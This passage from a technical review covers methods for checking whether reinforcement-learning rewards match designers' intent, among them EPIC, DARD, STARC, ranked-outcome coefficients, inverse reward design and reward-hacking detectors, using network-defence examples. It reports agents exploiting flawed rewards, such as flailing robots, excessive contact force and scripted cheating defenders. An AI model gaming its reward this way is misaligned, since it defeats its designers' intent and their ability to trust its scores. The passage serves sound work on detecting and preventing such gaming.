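In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose rewards for Hungry Thirsty that fitted a domain expert's preferences. Practitioners were 41% more likely to choose a reward that trained a good agent when they could see a score for how well each reward's ranking of episodes agreed with the expert's. They also found the task less demanding with the score, and nine of the 11 preferred having it. The study is small, and its participants selected rewards instead of writing them, but it suggests that designers can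 use an owner's judgements if those judgements are in a convenient form.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for people with no training in reinforcement learning. The designer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds measurable outcomes for these objectives, drops redundant ones, and sets the weights by asking the owner to choose between invented outcomes.

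An example with two outcomes shows how the last step works. Suppose an owner would accept at most N restorations of ordinary machines to prevent one turn of disruption on the critical server, where N is between 1 and 1,024. The designer first asks whether the owner would accept 32 restorations. If the owner says yes, the designer next asks about 181, and if the owner says no, the designer asks about 6. After five such questions, the designer knows N to within about 25%. In the full method, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes.

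This would have caught many of the odd exchange rates in published rewards, because the owner would have had to agree to them. But the method treats every answer as final. If the owner's true figure is 20 and they mistakenly say yes to 32, the later questions all concern higher numbers and the procedure settles just above 32, with no contradiction to reveal the mistake. It also assumes a weighted sum, so it can't represent an owner who wants a strict limit on risk. Shi and Knox present the method and its theory and leave trials with real users to future work.

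Shi and Knox let a designer drop an outcome as redundant if the reward already covers all its causes. This step carries another risk, because the designer may overlook a cause. For example, a network designer might penalise intrusions and restorations but not users' lost work, assuming that nothing else interrupts users. If decoys also interrupted them, the reward would not penalise the work lost as a result.

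*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses language models to build a list of measurable features through a structured discussion modelled on how human experts might proceed. It then fits the reward to preferences from people or from a language model. The resulting rewards were closer to the true one than rewards that a language model wrote directly.

Other systems automate trial and error. A language model writes several rewards as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. Rewards produced this way typically far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six such systems on simulated robots. The paper also tests 30 design choices, such as how much history the model is given, and finds that only four clearly helped.

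The benchmark scores did not always reflect what people wanted. On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and judged all nine unnatural, with robots flailing instead of walking or crawling. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

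The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark for simple manipulation (0.78) but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36). The paper suggests this is because contact force is hard to see in a video, and recommends giving measurements such as contact force to any language model that judges the results. A person or model reviewing a network defender would likewise need the simulator's record of which machines the attacker held.

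## Tests of whether a reward matches its designer's intent

A designer watching a trained agent will find it hard to tell whether its behaviour comes from the reward or from the training, and that behaviour is evidence only about the simulator the agent trained in. Designers can also test the reward itself, often before any agent has learned from it. Most of these tests compare the reward with a second reward or with people's judgements.

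### The EPIC distance

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because functions with different values can have the same best policy. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 or adding potential-based shaping changes the values but not the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance that neither change affects, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

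The calculation begins by putting each reward into a standard form, a step called canonicalisation. For an action *a* that leads from state *s* to state *s*′, the standard form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters *S*, *S*′ and *A* are random states and actions, each independent of the others. To see why shaping disappears, add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward and let *m* be the average potential. The four terms then change by

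$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + \big[\gamma^2 m-\gamma\Phi(s')\big] + \big[\Phi(s)-\gamma m\big] + \big[\gamma m-\gamma^2 m\big] = 0$$

The designer then takes a sample of transitions, calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over that sample, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

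EPIC therefore measures which behavior a reward function encourages, but not how easily an agent can learn from it. Dividing all of CAGE 2's penalties by 10 more than doubled the losses against one attacker, yet the EPIC distance between the original and scaled rewards is zero.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves a correlation unchanged. Gleave and colleagues assume that episodes never end, in which case this is harmless. In the power-grid example, though, adding 2 points per step removed the incentive for an early blackout. EPIC would not detect that difference unless the sample included the steps after a blackout, when both rewards are zero.

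By design, the calculation also doesn't use the environment's rules. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends, both rewards have the same best policy, so watching trained agents would suggest that the rewards are equivalent. But their EPIC distance is 0.27, and if the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under one reward stays further from the edge than under the other. Two network-defence rewards could likewise produce the same defender against a weak attacker but different defenders against a strong one.

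### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by maximising the wrong reward. If π*ₐ* and π*ᵦ* are the best policies under rewards *A* and *B*, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D(R_A,R_B)$$

The constant *K* must be large enough that, for every transition, *K* times the transition's share of the sample is at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at any given time. If a best policy makes a transition that is missing from the sample, no value of *K* is large enough, and the guarantee does not hold.

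The guarantee is weak even with a good sample. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8*K*). Sampling every combination of states and actions equally leaves no gaps, but *K* can then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For CAGE 2, this maximum *K* is about 370 trillion if each of the 13 hosts is clean, entered or fully controlled.

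The experiments are more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues measured how far four learned rewards for a maze task were from the true reward, and trained new agents on each learned reward. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | True return, same maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
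| Labels for individual steps | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations (states only) | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separated the good rewards from the bad ones, and the ranking stayed the same when the sample came from an expert or from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Smaller differences in distance mean little, since the reward at a distance of 0.07 produced a better agent in the new maze than the true reward did. The test is also fast, with a rough estimate taking 17 seconds on a simpler task.

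### What DARD and STARC corrected

EPIC's standard form samples states independently, so many of the transitions it evaluates are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a room. A hand-written formula usually still gives these transitions sensible values, but a learned reward may give them arbitrary ones because its training data included no such transitions.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, corrected this with a distance called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could follow, or nearly follow, the current ones. In one test, they built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and was random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on this reward did well. Its distance from the true reward was zero under DARD but 0.64 under EPIC.

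On a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It gave the reward learned from preferences a distance of 0.165 and the one learned from labels a distance of 0.182, where lower is better, but agents trained on them earned 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, but it needs a model that stays accurate after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, which could be a problem on a quiet network.

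EPIC can also assign a small distance to two rewards that rank every pair of defenders in opposite orders, which is a more serious fault for hand-written rewards. Suppose two rewards share a penalty for hardware failures that no defender can prevent, and this penalty accounts for 99% of the variance of each. The remaining 1% depends on what the defender does, and the rewards are exact opposites on that part. Their correlation is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the distance is only 0.1.

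Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances without this fault. One version standardises a reward as

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S') - V(s)\big]$$

where *V* is the expected return of some fixed policy. The result is how much better or worse an action is than that policy's usual choice. Hardware failures drop out because they are equally likely whatever the defender does. The calculation then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the two are.

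A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also proved that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns. EPIC gives neither bound on that share. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

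Estimates of the distance between rewards are rough in larger environments. On the robot arm, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of zero, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, and all four test rewards were in the right order. Designers can therefore use such estimates to rank rewards, but not to certify that a reward matches their intent.

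### When the sample lacks the critical loss

All three distances need a reference reward. A designer who had the right one could train on it, but the distances are still useful when a reference exists for another reason. For example, a designer could compare the published formula with the rewards that the simulator's code computes. In CAGE 4, this could have exposed the undocumented penalty for restoring a machine. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because rewards that agree are more likely to be right, although rewards that share a flaw will also agree.

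Choosing the sample is the harder problem for asset defence, as the earlier example of a rarely attacked server shows. The reference reward deducts 1 point for ordinary losses, which occur on 10% of steps, and 10 points for losing the server. Of the two flawed rewards, one ignores the loss of the server and the other adds 10 points for it.

Let *q* be the share of sampled steps on which the attacker holds the server, independently of the other machines. All three rewards depend only on the state that a step ends in, so canonicalisation just subtracts a constant from each. The variance is 0.09 for the ordinary losses and *v* = 100*q*(1 − *q*) for the server losses, which gives these correlations with the reference:

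$$\rho_{\text{ignores}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{0.09+v}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{pays}} = \frac{0.09-v}{0.09+v}$$

| Sampled steps with the server lost | Distance if the reward ignores the loss | Distance if it pays for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

When loss of the server is common in the sample, both rewards have a large EPIC distance from the reference. When the loss occurs on one step in 100,000, the reward that ignores the server is as close to the reference as the good rewards in the maze experiment were to theirs. When the sample contains no such loss, even a reward that pays the defender to surrender the server appears to match the reference perfectly.

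The theorem holds in every row. A defender that maximised the reversed reward would leave the attacker on the server almost all the time, so if the sample contains one loss per 100,000 steps, *K* would have to be close to 100,000. But the designer sees only the distance, and would have to calculate *K* separately to learn that the distance guarantees nothing.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this kind of flaw to test their method. It matched the true reward in the maze except near one spot far from the goal, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on a sample of random behaviour and 0.00005 on a sample of expert behaviour, and agents trained on it scored −30.4. A sample that mixed random and expert behaviour included visits to the misleading spot, which raised the distance to 0.397.

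For a server, the designer could get the same effect by starting some episodes with the attacker already close to it. The distance then depends partly on how many such episodes the designer includes, so only distances from the same sample are comparable. Changing to DARD or STARC doesn't help if the designer estimates them from a sample that doesn't include the loss of the asset.

### Comparison with human rankings

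An owner who can't write a reference reward may still be able to say which of two outcomes is worse. The score that Muslimani and colleagues gave practitioners to help them choose rewards, called the trajectory alignment coefficient, is built from such judgements. The designer calculates the return of each outcome and counts the pairs that the owner and the reward put in the same order, *P*, and in opposite orders, *Q*. The coefficient is

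$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where *X*₀ counts pairs that only the reward ties and *Y*₀ counts pairs that only the owner ties. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential-based shaping does not affect it as long as the outcomes share the same starting conditions and the task has no fixed end.

The outcomes can include gambles, so the coefficient can test attitudes to risk. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes 10% of the time and drives safely the rest of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rather stay parked. The reward ranks the other five pairs of outcomes correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

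The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, even though the one wrong pair in that example is the one that matters for safety. Twelve outcomes form 66 pairs, so a reward that misorders only one of them still scores (65 − 1)/66 = 0.97. The designer needs to see which pairs are wrong as well as the overall score.

In a study of the coefficient, practitioners who saw only the two rewards on offer picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked it 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with the rewards alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the chart as well. A real owner's ranking would take time to collect and might contain mistakes, but the study took the expert's ranking from the task's own score,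 which avoided both problems.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues set a more realistic task. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, using an expert's choice of the better clip in each of 15 pairs of video clips. Everyone saw the return of each clip, and six of the eleven also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if not.

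The standard error in the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points. The group had five people, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. One more successful participant would have doubled the group's average, so the size of the coefficient's benefit is very uncertain. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

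To save this labour, Muslimani, Du and colleagues also had a program find the weights that best agree with a person's choices. Using 148 pairs, the program produced rewards that led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a standard learning method and 100% for the simulator's own reward. The difference between 70% and 50% was not statistically significant.

The program largely disregards pairs that strongly contradict its current weights, which limits the effect of people's mistakes. But this could be dangerous for a critical asset. If only three of 148 pairs involve the server and the current weights get them badly wrong, the program may treat the owner's most important judgements as errors.

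### A test set for a defended server

A designer can test a network-defence reward in an afternoon with a short list of deliberately awkward pairs of outcomes. The example below uses a factory owner who puts production first, fears the theft of designs, and would rather lose a few workstations for a while than send the staff home. In each row, this owner would choose the outcome on the right. The numbers are undiscounted returns over 100 turns under CAGE 2's published formula.

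| Outcome the owner rejects | Return | Outcome the owner chooses | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker disrupts the operational server for one turn, then blue restores it | −12 | Attacker holds four extra workstations for all 100 turns | −40 |
| All users are cut off throughout, with no intrusion | 0 | Attacker holds one workstation for five turns, then blue restores it | −1.5 |
| Attacker sits on the operational server throughout, copying files | −100 | Blue restores ten machines after false alarms | −10 |
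| Blue leaves an attacker on a workstation for the last eight turns | −0.8 | Blue restores the workstation at once | −1 |
| There is a 1% risk that the attacker disrupts the server throughout | −11 | Blue restores twelve machines as a precaution | −12 |
| Attacker enters an enterprise server 20 times and blue evicts it each time | −40 | Attacker never gets in | 0 |

The formula's ranking matches the owner's on two pairs, the copied files and the repeated evictions, and differs from it on the other four. Its coefficient is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

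The failures also show what to repair. Raising the penalty for disruption from 10 to 50 puts the one-turn disruption and the 1% risk in the right order. Lowering the penalty for restoring a workstation to 0.5 fixes the case of the intruder in the last eight turns. Changing the existing weights can't fix the pair involving users who lose their connection, because the formula has no term for them. Deducting 0.1 per turn for each disconnected user would be enough. CAGE 2's defender has no action for cutting users off, but the omission would matter in a simulator that has one.

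A different owner might reject some of these answers, for example by accepting one turn of lost production to keep four workstations clean, which is a reason to ask the owner before training. The coefficient also depends on which pairs the designer chooses, much as EPIC depends on its sample. If the designer added 60 easy pairs that the original formula ranks correctly, the formula's coefficient would rise from −0.33 to 0.88, even though its four faults would remain.

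Muslimani and colleagues recommend including different kinds of outcomes, and in their small grid task a set of 12 outcomes gave nearly the same results as one of 1,200. For a server, the set has to include the rare, disastrous outcomes even if no simulated defender has ever produced them. The designer can write these by hand, because calculating a return requires only a record of events.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simpler check of this kind in CARD, a system in which a language model writes the rewards. CARD stores earlier trajectories and accepts a new reward for training only if that reward ranks the successful trajectories above the failed ones. This can prevent a lot of wasted training, but it can't reveal whether the reward gives two kinds of failure the wrong relative weights.

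### Treating the written reward as evidence

A test set covers only situations that someone thought of. To handle the others, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and acts cautiously elsewhere.

Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let a true reward be a list of weights *w* on measurable features. If the agent optimises the written reward *w̃* in the training environment, the features average φ̃. The probability that *w* is what the designer wants is then

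$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

*P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before seeing the written reward. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose the written reward leads to 2 workstation-turns under the attacker's control per episode, and the only real alternative would have led to 20. With β at 0.1, a designer who disliked captured workstations, with a true weight of −1, would have written this reward with probability

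$$\frac{e^{-0.2}}{e^{-0.2}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.86$$

A designer who liked captured workstations, with a weight of +1, would have written this reward function with probability 0.14. If the designer was equally likely beforehand to like or dislike captured workstations, the agent now assigns an 86% probability to their being bad.

If the attacker never reached the critical server in training, every weight on the server leads to the same behaviour there, so the written weight is no evidence of the designer's intent. The agent keeps its initial uncertainty, for example between weights of −10, 0 and +10 for each turn that the attacker holds the server.

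Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent choose the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the attacker now threatens the server. One plan clears every workstation but loses the server for five turns, and the other guards the server but leaves the attacker 20 workstation-turns. If the written reward omits the server, an agent that takes it literally scores these plans 0 and −20 and gives up the server. An agent that compares worst cases scores them −50 and −20 and guards the server.

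This calculation depends on how the designer describes the features. If the feature were the number of turns with a clean server, the plans' worst cases over 100 turns would be −950 and −1,020 under the same three weights, and the cautious agent would give up the server. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem, compared several reference points, and found that measuring each feature relative to its average in training worked best. That method gives the right answer here because the server was always clean in training.

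*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in a grid where a robot had to reach a target. The training map contained dirt and grass, and the test map also contained lava, which the written reward did not mention. Robots that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while cautious robots mostly avoided it, even when they had no direct lava sensor. The task was much harder for every method when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The experimenters generated the written rewards themselves, so the results are not evidence about the mistakes human designers make.

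Caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. A network defender might refuse to use an emergency measure that never came up in training, and during an attack it may have no harmless default to fall back on. The central assumption of inverse reward design can also fail, as it did for about half of the participants who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The method would treat their faulty rewards as good evidence of what they wanted.

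Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected later systems to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this by asking the designer to compare candidate rewards. It also shows that the method needs a lot of information in advance, including which rewards the designer could have written and how the agent would behave under each. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several cautious strategies, such as taking the worst case separately in each state or once for the whole trajectory. In the lava experiments, the state-by-state version was more robust.

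### Looking for ways to cheat

People who have just written a reward tend to check that good behaviour scores well, but it is just as important to check whether bad behaviour does too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes such a check for two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling. After finding that high-scoring trained robots moved unnaturally, the researchers hand-wrote two simple scripts, one that made a robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the trained robots. Since the scripts involved no training, their scores show that the rewards were at fault.

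A designer of network defences could script three simple defenders: one that wipes a machine every turn, one that disconnects everybody, and one that repeatedly lets the attacker in and evicts it. If any of them scores close to the best trained agent, the reward needs revision. These scripts take little effort to write, but they only reveal loopholes that a person can imagine.

Human reviewers are more reliable on some questions than on others. In that study, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. On the humanoid tasks, their ratings of completion correlated only weakly with the official score (0.26).

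Another approach is to change the conditions of scoring and see whether the score responds as it should. In the audit of CAGE 4, switching off one check lowered a defender's score by 146 points although activity on the network was the same. The opposite test would place a silent intruder on a critical machine, which wouldn't change the score under CAGE 4's published tables.

Automatic detectors, like those Pan and colleagues built for aberrant policies, look for cheating in an agent's episodes. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested the combination on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. It found 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. Both figures deserve some caution, because the paper elsewhere describes the same 2,156 episodes as free of hacking, which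 would make the figures impossible.

Even if the reported figures are accurate, a much larger share of alarms would be false where reward hacking is rare. If 20% of the labelled episodes were hacked, the detectors raised false alarms on about 5.6% of normal episodes. With the same error rates and hacking in 1% of episodes, about 87% of alarms would be false.

Two of the six detectors also compare the training reward with a measure of the true objective, which a designer usually lacks. Another flags scores far outside the usual range, with an upper limit equal to the upper quartile plus three times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. This fails for a reward made only of penalties. If a quarter of scores are below −20 and a quarter are above −14, the limit is −14 + 3 × 6 = +4, so a defender that cheated to get a perfect score of 0 would not be flagged.

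The table compares how someone defending a critical server might use the tests. The sanity checks in the review of published designs had already found faults in some driving rewards through arithmetic alone.

| Test | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A reference reward and a sample of transitions | Different priorities, even if they don't yet change behaviour | Losses absent from the sample, and disagreements hidden by a large shared penalty |
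| DARD | The same, plus a model of what can follow each action | Different priorities in learned rewards | Losses absent from the sample, and errors in the model |
| STARC | A reference reward and a simulator | Any difference in how two rewards rank policies, if calculated exactly | Rare losses, if estimated from a sample |
| Ranked outcomes | An owner's time and a dozen or more varied outcomes | Exchange rates and risks that the owner rejects | Outcomes that nobody included |
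| Inverse reward design | The training environment, the relevant features and the rewards that the designer could have written | Situations in which the written reward is no guide to intent | Mistakes about familiar situations, and features missing from the list |
| Scripted bad defenders | A simulator and some imagination | Loopholes that a person can foresee | Loopholes that only a trained agent would find |
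| Changed scoring conditions | Control over the simulator and its true state | Penalties for things that did no harm, and harm without a penalty | Harm that nobody thought to stage |
| Episode detectors | Trained agents and, for some detectors, a true score | Unusual behaviour and broken links between reward and objective | Cheating that looks normal, and rare cheating among many false alarms |
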